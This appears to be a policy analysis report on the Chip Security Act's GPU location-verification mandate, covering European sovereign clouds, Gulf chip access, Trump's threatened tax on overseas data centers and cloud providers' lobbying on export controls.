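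Choosing a European cloud provider doesn't always avoid the CLOUD Act, since a provider with a US branch may also be within reach of US courts. A provider with no US business is mostly out of reach, even if its data center is full of Nvidia GPUs. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, applies to the hardware. Under the June 2026 text, a German cloud's newly imported GPUs would need a security mechanism just as Amazon's would, so a customer couldn't avoid the mandate by changing providers without also changing chips.

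### European rules and sovereign clouds

Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has required cloud providers to protect non-personal data held in the EU from foreign government access that would conflict with European law. An American provider could therefore receive a US order to hand over data that European law requires it to withhold.

France goes further with SecNumCloud, a security label for clouds that handle sensitive data. A provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may own no more than 24% of it individually or 39% together. Microsoft and Amazon can't meet those terms on their own.

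In October 2025, the European Commission published a scoring system for its own €180 million cloud purchase. It rates providers on eight aspects of sovereignty, including the origin of their hardware and firmware. A European cloud running American chips could lose points on that measure, so a tracking mandate might hurt the hyperscalers' local competitors as well. The EU has also been preparing a broader law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, since 2025.

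The hyperscalers have responded by selling sovereign clouds, versions of their services that limit foreign control. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. Amazon owns it through a German company, and EU residents run it separately from the rest of AWS. In France, the defense company Thales controls S3NS, a joint venture with Google that runs Google's cloud software. S3NS got the SecNumCloud label in December 2025. Microsoft supplies similar partner-run clouds, Bleu in France and Delos in Germany.

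When a hyperscaler gives up more control to reassure Europeans, it can promise Washington less. Amazon keeps custody of the chips in Brandenburg, so it could certify them to the Commerce Department itself, but a US court could also order Amazon, as the owner, to obtain the data. Such an order would be much harder to enforce against S3NS. But Google couldn't honestly promise Commerce that it had continuous control of S3NS's chips, so S3NS would have to show that it was reliable, admit auditors or use location checks.

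BIS's planned record of exported chips could make American clouds harder to sell abroad, even when the data centers are in Brandenburg. The term "end-user" is undefined. If it means the cloud's customer, a German ministry renting GPUs there would have to accept that a US agency might hold its name alongside the chips' serial numbers.

### Where would a wary buyer go?

A buyer that distrusts the United States might fear that US authorities will read its data, monitor its hardware or cut off its service. The fear of a cutoff grew in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself.

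A chip security mandate would add mainly to the fear of monitoring. The buyer's options compare as follows.

| Option | US access to data through the operator | Chip security mandate | Dependence on the US for new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hyperscaler | Possible under the CLOUD Act | Applies, though operator certification might be enough | Yes |
| American software run by a local partner | Harder, if the American company has no access | Applies; the partner must qualify for certification or use another mechanism | Yes |
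| Local cloud with Nvidia chips | Unlikely, unless the operator has US business | Applies; Nvidia also requires its tracking software at foreign neoclouds | Yes |
| Local cloud with Chinese chips | Unlikely, unless the operator has US business | Doesn't apply | No, but using some Chinese chips may break US rules |

A buyer who objects only to monitoring software might be better off with Microsoft than with Nebius, because Microsoft might satisfy Commerce with a statement about its inventory, while Nebius has to run Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. But such buyers are probably unusual, since most who object to an American company monitoring the chips would also object to one running the whole data center.

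The evidence that wary buyers will still choose an American cloud is mostly indirect. *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that AWS plans to invest €18 billion in Germany next year and that Google has committed €13 billion to Finland. The companies evidently expect demand to last, but they made these plans before any mandate, and some of the Finnish capacity will run Google's own products, such as Search and YouTube.

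There is better evidence that buyers want local control of American chips. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (The National, 2026) describes Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company that lets governments and businesses run AI on their own infrastructure. Aleria plans to install 3,000 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Switzerland. Its chief executive, Eric Leandri, said that the turmoil at Nvidia had strengthened his confidence in the chipmaker, and that sovereignty doesn't require complete technological independence. Leandri is a partner of Nvidia and would be unlikely to say otherwise, but Aleria's plan fits the pattern in Europe, where buyers have objected to American operators far more than to American GPUs.

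The claim that buyers will turn to Chinese hardware comes mainly from opponents of the mandate. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members sell chips and cloud services, predicts that Chinese companies would market their products as tracking-free. He calls allies' existing worries about US technology unfounded but says a mandate would deepen them. He doesn't name a customer that has switched. He also objected that the bill raised the possibility of workload verification, which the June text no longer mentions.

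China's questioning of Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025 is the best-known case of a government objecting to tracking, although the chip had no mandated tracking feature. CSIS notes that the claims Chinese regulators cited came from US experts, and that the regulators acted weeks after the Trump administration let H20 sales resume. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and in August Nvidia told some suppliers to pause production.

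Even a suggestion that chips could be tracked can give a government a reason to discourage companies from buying them. But Beijing had two other reasons to object. It wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and the mandate is meant to keep chips from the Chinese government. Neither reason applies to a Brazilian telecoms company.

CSIS also compares tracked chips to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly over US control of its software. Those countries could buy European fighters instead, but buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same US approvals. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules.

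For now, a mandate seems more likely to send wary buyers to local clouds that use American chips than to Chinese hardware. The hyperscalers would lose those customers, but Nvidia would still sell the chips.

### Who controls the chips in the Gulf?

Gulf governments have capital, land and cheap energy, so they can bargain for more control than most host countries. G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, leads the consortium building a five-gigawatt campus with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The campus will house a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE. G42 is building the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it, and Cisco is supplying network security.

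Reuters reported in May 2025 that, under a preliminary agreement, US companies were to receive about 80% of the advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and G42 the other 20%. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would run the data centers and sell American-managed cloud services across the region.

Ownership still matters under the bills in the defense package. If Oracle's staff control the chips but G42 owns them, Oracle could perhaps certify them under the Chip Security Act. But it couldn't use the AI Overwatch Act's exemption, which requires the trusted company to own the chips as well as control them.

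A BIS rule that took effect on July 10, 2026 gave the UAE better terms than its neighbors. It moved the country into a group of close US partners but limited license-free AI chips to approved recipients, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Those recipients include UAE government agencies, G42 and its cloud division, Core42. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, also have license-free access for their UAE projects.

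G42's access has an unusual condition. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* says G42's approval expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. According to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), G42 and Core42 can still ask BIS to renew their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 10.

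Nobody outside BIS seems to know what G42 would have to do to become a US company. It could mean registering in an American state or selling a majority stake. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that US export control experts had never seen such language, and that G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. Microsoft already owns part of G42.

Making G42 American wouldn't necessarily help the hyperscalers. If BIS recognized a new US headquarters, G42 could claim the same exclusion as Microsoft in Malaysia and apply to certify its own chips. More of the world's computing power would then count as American, but G42 would also become a stronger competitor. Its customers would have a new reason to worry about the CLOUD Act, although Core42 already runs computing capacity in New York and may be within reach of US courts.

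Saudi Arabia has less secure access to chips. Its main AI company, Humain, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Last year the United States approved sales to Humain and G42 of chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s each, but Humain still depends on a license that BIS can revoke. The Washington Examiner's *Musk plans Saudi data center as part of Trump strategy* reports that Elon Musk announced plans for a 500-megawatt xAI data center in the kingdom the day after the American and Saudi governments signed an AI agreement.

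The approved number of chips is small compared with the region's plans. The 35,000 chips would use about 69 megawatts, at 142 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GB300s. Humain wants more than six gigawatts of capacity by 2034, so it will need many more approvals. It would be one of the clearest beneficiaries if BIS ever accepted chip verification in exchange for easier licensing. Chiara Spina, a professor at the business school Insead, similarly argues in The National that the UAE could compete by investing in data centers that prove to be extremely safe.

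War has made physical security an issue in negotiations with cloud providers. Attacks in March 2026 hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it couldn't restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones there. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had struck another Amazon site, in Bahrain, because the site supported US military intelligence. American ownership can make a data center a target, but a hyperscaler can move work to other countries after an attack, which a government running its own data center can't easily do.

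An attack would also complicate the use of any chip security mechanism. A GPU buried in rubble can't respond to a location check, so an operator would need to document its destruction before certifying that every chip was accounted for.

The Gulf's terms could change with US politics. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether an Abu Dhabi company's purchase of 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, influenced the chip approvals. They said they would investigate if they won Congress, and they won it in November. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that he doesn't expect a full reversal, because the hyperscalers and the Gulf now depend on each other.

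### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

On November 20, Trump described two different policies in the same press briefing. He first said the United States would not allow companies to build data centers in other countries. Then, Mollman reports, he said "If they do that, they can", but they would pay a "tremendous tax". The White House's summary, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026), describes a ban but doesn't explain how it would work. Trump said he hadn't yet told his officials about the plan.

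His explanation was that "China will take all of them", according to the Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. That reasoning conflicts with the rule BIS issued earlier that week, which treats American ownership as a safeguard against diversion in Malaysia and four other countries.

A tax would face serious legal problems. Bragg (2026) points out in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* that only Congress can impose federal taxes. Democrats will control both chambers from January. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) adds that Trump named no legal authority, and cites *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency powers law didn't let the president impose tariffs. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports, so even Congress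 couldn't simply tax GPUs as they left the country. It could more easily tax companies' profits from data centers abroad.

Trump could do more to limit this expansion through export controls. BIS can require licenses for advanced chips going to other countries. The five-country rule, which is still open for comment, excludes US-headquartered companies, and BIS could remove that exclusion. A hyperscaler might then be unable to get GPUs for a data center it had already built in Johor.

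Either measure could cost far more than a chip security mandate. A one-time 10% tax on the $530 million cluster in the earlier example would be $53 million. That is about 74 times what the company would spend on a year of verification, and roughly the rent it would lose during a three-month wait for a license.

Google's project in Finland was Trump's main example. He had already objected to it on September 14, writing that Google was going there because permits were too difficult to get in the United States, according to Republic World's *Trump 'Not Happy' with Google's Finland AI Plan*. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said he didn't see withdrawal as a possibility because Google had extensive contracts there, Dagens PS's *Trump kräver att Google stoppar miljardsatsningen i Finland* reports. Separately, construction has been at a standstill since September because Google felled about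 400,000 trees without an impact study and the authorities ordered it to stop, according to Journal de l'économie's *Finlande, un chantier de data center Google suspendu*.

No order, bill or clarification appears to have followed Trump's remarks by December 5, but the remarks may still affect buyers. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* quotes Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, as saying that if one press conference in Washington can cast doubt on Australia's AI plans, "we don't have sovereignty. We have a lease." Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, was calmer, saying that American companies have a strong incentive to build abroad because keeping everything in one country would leave them vulnerable.

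American cloud providers also have customers who need them to operate abroad. Some governments require data to stay within their borders, and distant servers respond more slowly. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* warns that American companies could therefore lose those markets under such a ban.

It isn't clear whether Trump's plan would cover data centers that American companies only lease. If it didn't, the hyperscalers could get around the plan by renting capacity from foreign operators, as Microsoft does in Norway, and keep many of their overseas customers. But another company's technicians would have the chips, and the hyperscalers would find it harder to certify the chips under the Chip Security Act.

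## What have cloud providers lobbied for, and does it match their interests?

The hyperscalers have said a lot about export controls but almost nothing about chip security mechanisms. In early 2025 all four criticized the AI Diffusion Rule, although it would have given them advantages over most foreign rivals. Later that year Microsoft and, reportedly, Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia opposed. Neither the four hyperscalers nor CoreWeave and Nebius appear to have taken a public position on the Chip Security Act. A trade group that represents cloud companies has opposed the bill, but not all of its members share that position.

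### What a lobbying disclosure shows

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that lobby the US government must file quarterly reports listing their total lobbying spending, the bills and other subjects their lobbyists raised, and the parts of government they contacted. They don't have to disclose which side they took or how much they spent on each bill, so a filing that lists the Chip Security Act shows only that the company lobbied on it. If Microsoft and Nvidia both listed the GAIN AI Act in the same quarter, their entries could look identical, even though Microsoft supported the bill and Nvidia opposed it.

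Lobbying totals are easy to misread because they cover every subject a company lobbies on. At the December 3 hearing, according to Eastland, Senator Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act. Particle.news' *Microsoft and Amazon Line Up Behind GAIN AI Act*, a news summary from the time, put Nvidia's disclosed lobbying for 2025 at about $3.5 million. If that covered the three quarters for which reports were due by then, Nvidia was spending about $4.7 million a year on all subjects. Banks's figure therefore looks more like Nvidia's total lobbying spending for the year than its spending against one bill. Amazon has spent more than $10 million a year on federal lobbying in recent years, on subjects ranging from taxes to drones.

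Written comments on a proposed rule are better evidence, because a company has to explain what it wants changed. But BIS issued the Diffusion Rule without asking for comments first, so the companies made their case in blog posts, interviews, testimony and a submission to the White House.

### The campaign against the AI Diffusion Rule

Oracle attacked the Diffusion Rule earliest and hardest, starting before BIS published it. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, executive vice president Ken Glueck (2024) called the rule a worse government technology idea than the Clipper chip. The comparison was odd because the rule didn't require any feature in a chip.

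In a later, more specific post, *America Last?*, Glueck (2025) objected that the 7% limit for each Tier 2 country tied exports to unrelated domestic business, since a company could export more AI chips by running more gaming chips in the United States. A company already at its limit in Malaysia would have had to add about 143,000 GPUs to its total fleet to put 10,000 more there.

He also pointed out that if an American company kept the required half of its computing power at home and used its full Tier 2 allowance, only a quarter would be left for all 18 allies in Tier 1.

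His other main complaint was about security standards. Companies that wanted trusted status had to follow FedRAMP High, a US government standard for sensitive federal data. Glueck wrote that no data center abroad met it because, among other things, it requires data centers to be in a place under US jurisdiction. BIS can't have intended to bar all foreign data centers from a program meant for them, but Oracle had reason to want that cleared up before it applied.

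Percentage limits also hurt smaller hyperscalers more. A company with computing power equal to a million H100s could have put the equivalent of 70,000 in Malaysia, but one with 200,000 could have put only 14,000 there. Oracle had a smaller cloud business than Microsoft or Amazon, and in October 2024 it had announced plans to invest more than $6.5 billion in Malaysia.

Supporters in the government argued that the rule would protect American hyperscalers from foreign competition. Glueck (2025) answered in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that "we don't need a ride, we need government to get out of the way." The rule is a useful test of whether hyperscalers want rules that burden their rivals. Suppose the company with a million H100s wanted to put 100,000 in Malaysia. If the rule limited it to 70,000, it would need to make 43% more profit per GPU to earn the same total profit. Weaker competition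 might raise profits, but probably not by that much.

Microsoft was more accommodating at first. In January 2025 it said it was "confident" it could comply, according to SunStar's *Google urges for less stringent AI copyright rules*. On February 27 its president, Brad Smith, was much more critical in a Microsoft post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, arguing that the rule would push Tier 2 countries toward Chinese suppliers.

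According to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft chief urges Trump to scrap two-tier AI export policy*, Microsoft's Smith wanted to simplify the rule and remove the tiers but keep its key security provisions. This position fits Microsoft's interests closely. The company planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, so it would probably have met the requirement to keep half of its computing power there. It also already had the staff and procedures for strict security. The limits on Tier 2 countries were its main problem, since it was developing data centers in the United Arab Emirates with G42.

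Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, joined in a few hours after Smith, voicing concern about limits on countries that are "natural allies of the US," according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs*. He said that if American companies didn't supply those countries with chips, they would lose the business and the relationships to other suppliers. Huang had made a similar appeal, so the cloud companies and their main chip supplier agreed on this issue.

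In March, Google submitted comments on a national AI plan to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Fortune (2025), it complained of "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers" but accepted that the rule's security goals might be valid. Cloud companies' biggest customers don't always share their views on exports. The AI company Anthropic, which rents much of its computing power from Google and Amazon, wanted even tighter limits on the H100s that Tier 2 countries could import.

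CoreWeave's position was milder and less specific. CoreWeave (2025) told a Senate committee on May 8 that export controls should precisely target the technologies, companies and countries that pose a real threat, and that the government should coordinate them with allies. It also argued that regulatory uncertainty hurts newer companies most. At the end of 2024, all 32 of its data centers were in the United States and Europe, so the Tier 2 limits affected its plans more than its existing business. Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on the day of the hearing, and CoreWeave didn't discuss location checks or any other chip feature in its written testimony.

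Smith testified at the same hearing. PYMNTS's *Tech Leaders Urge Congress for ‘Light-Touch’ AI Regulations* reports his view that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most widely will lead in AI. The Trump administration announced that month that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. Even so, Smith warned in July against new controls that could hold back American exporters of AI services, and suggested expanding or copying the May agreement with the UAE, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025). Under the agreement's preliminary terms, most of the UAE's advanced chips would go to American companies, so Microsoft was asking for more exports on terms that suited it well.

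### Who wanted the GAIN AI Act?

According to Particle.news's summary, the GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to give American buyers 15 days to claim advanced GPUs before shipping them to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The bill would also have exempted trusted US companies from some license requirements. It would not have required any chip security features, so a company's support for it doesn't show what the company thinks of location checks.

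Trade groups quickly opposed the measure. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) wrote to congressional leaders on September 5, 2025 that chip companies would find its requirements "impossible to comply with as a practical matter." It also objected that senators had added the measure to the defense bill without a committee review. Three days later, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) argued that the measure would slow licensing and help Chinese competitors. Meanwhile, supporters were lobbying Senate leaders, arguing that American buyers were short of chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025).

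In November the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's biggest customers, supported the bill (Business Recorder, *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia’s exports to China, WSJ reports*, 2025). According to the report, Microsoft had publicly endorsed it, while officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff that they supported it. Google and Meta hadn't taken a position. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, and neither Microsoft nor Amazon responded to its questions. The evidence is stronger for Microsoft, because its support was public, than for Amazon, where it depends on what unnamed people told reporters.

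Nvidia argued that the bill was unnecessary because the company would never deprive American customers of chips. The White House also lobbied against it. Negotiators left it out of the defense bill in December. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg story republished by Transport Topics, called this a win for Nvidia and a loss for Microsoft and Amazon.

Microsoft and Amazon had good commercial reasons to support the bill. They would have moved ahead of Chinese buyers in the line for GPUs and might have needed fewer licenses for their own data centers abroad. Nvidia would have borne most of the cost in lost or delayed sales to China.

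### Who has taken a side on the Chip Security Act?

The table sets out each company's known positions as of December 5, 2026. "None known" could mean support, opposition or a lack of interest.

| Company | AI Diffusion Rule | GAIN AI Act | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Said it could comply, then asked for an end to the tiers | Publicly in favor | None known |
| Amazon | Asked for changes | Reportedly in favor, in private | None known |
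| Google | Objected to the burden on US cloud companies | No position as of November 2025 | None known |
| Oracle | Wanted BIS to withdraw it | None known | None known |
| CoreWeave | Asked in general terms for precisely targeted controls | None known | None known |
| Nebius | None known | None known | None known |
| Nvidia | Opposed | Opposed | Belongs to two groups that opposed it; now requires tracking software at foreign neoclouds |

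The best evidence that cloud companies dislike the Chip Security Act is that ITI, a tech trade group, asked Congress on September 3, 2026, to remove the act and its two companion bills from the defense package. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) lists Google, OpenAI and Nvidia among ITI's members. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also belonged to ITI in recent years.

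An ITI spokesperson called this the "broad consensus position" of its members, but at least one member, Anthropic, disagreed. Anthropic supported all three bills and quit ITI over the letter. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, but that doesn't mean they share its view either.

ITI had been more careful a year earlier. In a September 2025 letter on behalf of 80 companies, ITI (2025) opposed the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act as it then stood, but added in a footnote that the letter wasn't "the position of any one company." Two months later, Microsoft and Amazon were reported to support the GAIN AI Act. If ITI could oppose a bill that Microsoft wanted, its opposition to the Chip Security Act doesn't show what Microsoft thinks of that bill.

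ITI opposes only a legal requirement for location verification, which it expects to deepen foreign customers' distrust. In DQIndia, Mike Flynn of ITI acknowledged that companies may have valid commercial reasons to use the technology, and the group supported a government study of it in 2025. Instead of a requirement, ITI preferred to give BIS more money, including a proposed $122 million budget increase. That is about ten times what the Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to cost BIS through 2031.

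In its 2025 letter, ITI also criticized the Remote Access Security Act, but it was more willing to negotiate on this bill. It welcomed some improvements in a Senate version and asked for clearer limits on what the rules would cover. Cloud companies would be expected to want such limits, since checks on customers put more of their revenue at risk than checks on chips. Remote access has since become an issue in the defense package too. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centers. ITI's members therefore had more than one reason to want that bill removed from the package.

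SIA also opposed the Chip Security Act, but it is mainly a chipmakers' group, so its view is better evidence of what Nvidia wanted at the time than of what cloud providers wanted. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud unit joined a coalition that SIA set up in 2021 to win subsidies for American chip factories, but that coalition had nothing to do with tracking.

Most industry support in June 2026 came from companies that could profit from the mandate. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in favor of the bill, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*, which summarizes an NBC News story. They argued that better verification could bring chipmakers faster export approvals, bigger deals and access to more markets, though the bill guarantees none of these. Five months later, BIS added license requirements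 for Malaysia and Indonesia, two of the countries where supporters had said verification would make sales safer.

One of the six was GeoComply, which would gain a new market if location checks on chips were mandated. NBC News lists Amazon Prime Video among the services GeoComply works with. Amazon evidently finds the product useful for controlling where people watch its films, but that isn't evidence either way about whether it wants similar checks on its GPUs.

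Nvidia changed course on November 30 by requiring tracking for foreign neoclouds. It also wants Congress to write the new rules on remote access into law, according to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud extra USA*. A law would also bind AMD and other competitors, and it would be harder for a court to strike down than BIS's rule. At the December hearing, Huang said the most advanced chips should go to American companies, which was roughly the idea behind the GAIN AI Act. Banks reminded him that he had called that bill "detrimental" to the United States, and Huang said he didn't recall it.

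Nvidia's tracking requirement does not establish that the company now supports the Chip Security Act. Nvidia already had the software, and the biggest change in the weeks before the announcement was the political pressure on the company. It may have adopted tracking to reassure Congress, to shape the rule that Commerce eventually writes, or both. The requirement leaves out the hyperscalers, so it gives them no new reason to take a side.

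### Are hyperscalers seeking exemptions?

The GAIN AI Act fits this explanation well. Its corporate backers liked the clause for trusted companies, according to investingLive (2025). A hyperscaler that moves thousands of servers a year would save a lot of time if it didn't need a license for each shipment. Microsoft needed licenses for its UAE data centers in 2025, so it knew how burdensome they were.

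The campaign against the Diffusion Rule fits less well. That rule offered American hyperscalers a single authorization for most of the world, yet all four companies criticized it. The conditions probably explain the difference. The Diffusion Rule limited how many chips they could install in each country and, by Oracle's account, tied trusted status to expensive security standards. GAIN had no volume limits. Microsoft and Amazon seem to value an exemption only if it doesn't cap their growth.

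Cloud providers might be expected to want an exemption like operator certification under the Chip Security Act, because it would spare them technical checks on each chip without limiting how many they could install abroad. Oracle described something close to it in February 2025, three months before the bill was introduced. Oracle's Glueck wrote, "We know exactly where these GPUs are and how they are being used." He suggested that a sensible system would rely on trusted companies to attest to their approved users and uses, and complained that the Diffusion Rule also required outside audits.

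But there is no public evidence that Oracle or any other hyperscaler asked for the certification option. The drafters added it in July 2025, and a chipmaker or a congressional aide could as easily have persuaded them to. ITI also kept opposing the bill after the option was added. If the hyperscalers most wanted easier compliance for American companies, they either didn't persuade their trade group to accept the revised bill or didn't try.

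The AI Overwatch Act offers trusted US companies an exemption much like the one in GAIN, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon appears to have endorsed it. Its annual audits and new limits on Chinese customers may have made it less attractive. The two companies may also have supported it privately, as Amazon reportedly did with GAIN.

### Or were they after scarce chips?

A simpler reason to support GAIN is that Microsoft and Amazon wanted more GPUs. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* describes preferential access to chips as a practical advantage for cloud companies after months of tight supply. This would also explain why neither has campaigned for the Chip Security Act, which wouldn't get them any more chips.

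The value of a right to buy chips ahead of Chinese customers depended on how much Nvidia could sell to China. In 2025 Huang described China as a potential $50 billion market, but actual sales have been much smaller. Eastland reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months that ended in October 2026. If Nvidia could have used the same production for GB200s at about $53,000 each, that would have been about 45,000 GPUs, shared among all its American customers. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China and has told investors to expect no revenue there, so that right would be worth much less today.

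Google's neutrality fits this explanation, because its own TPUs make it less dependent on Nvidia. Amazon's support fits less well, because Amazon also designs its own chips, though it still buys many GPUs.

Oracle is the hardest company to explain because it relies entirely on other companies' AI chips and should have wanted first refusal more than anyone, yet it has no known position on GAIN. It may have worried about offending Nvidia, or about a law aimed at China when it had large Chinese customers in Asia. Meta, another huge buyer of Nvidia's chips, also took no position, so demand for GPUs wasn't enough on its own to make a company lobby for the bill.

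### Are they afraid of offending Nvidia?

Cloud companies have reason to be careful with Nvidia, which decides who gets new GPUs first. Nvidia opposed chip tracking, at least through its trade groups, for most of the time Congress was considering the Chip Security Act. A hyperscaler that publicly supported the bill could have annoyed Nvidia and gained very little. Amazon supported GAIN only in private, which looks like this kind of caution.

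Microsoft's behavior is strong evidence that fear of Nvidia isn't the main reason Google, Amazon and Microsoft have said nothing about location checks. Microsoft publicly backed a bill that would have cost Nvidia sales in China, at the height of Nvidia's campaign against it. All three companies also spend billions of dollars a year on chips meant to replace Nvidia's, which probably bothers Nvidia more than a letter to Congress would.

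This explanation fits the neoclouds better. CoreWeave built its business on Nvidia's GPUs and told the Senate that it depends on close relationships with chipmakers. Nvidia has also been one of its shareholders. A public fight with Nvidia would be far more dangerous for CoreWeave than for Amazon. Nebius also buys from Nvidia and now has to run Nvidia's software.

Nvidia's change of course is a partial test of whether fear of Nvidia kept cloud companies quiet. If it did, some companies that support tracking should start to say so, now that they can do it without contradicting Nvidia. None had by December 5, but Nvidia had made its announcement only five days earlier, and the defense package was almost finished.

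The hyperscalers may also not care very much. On the earlier assumptions, a compliance team and outside audits for a million chips abroad might cost about $5.8 million a year, or 0.007% of the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. The Diffusion Rule was worth a public campaign because it would have limited where Microsoft could build. A location check or an annual statement is hardly worth one, especially when ITI will argue against it and take the criticism. The companies' interest should grow once Commerce proposes a rule and has to choose between audits, certification and software, because each company could then file comments asking for the mechanism that suits it.
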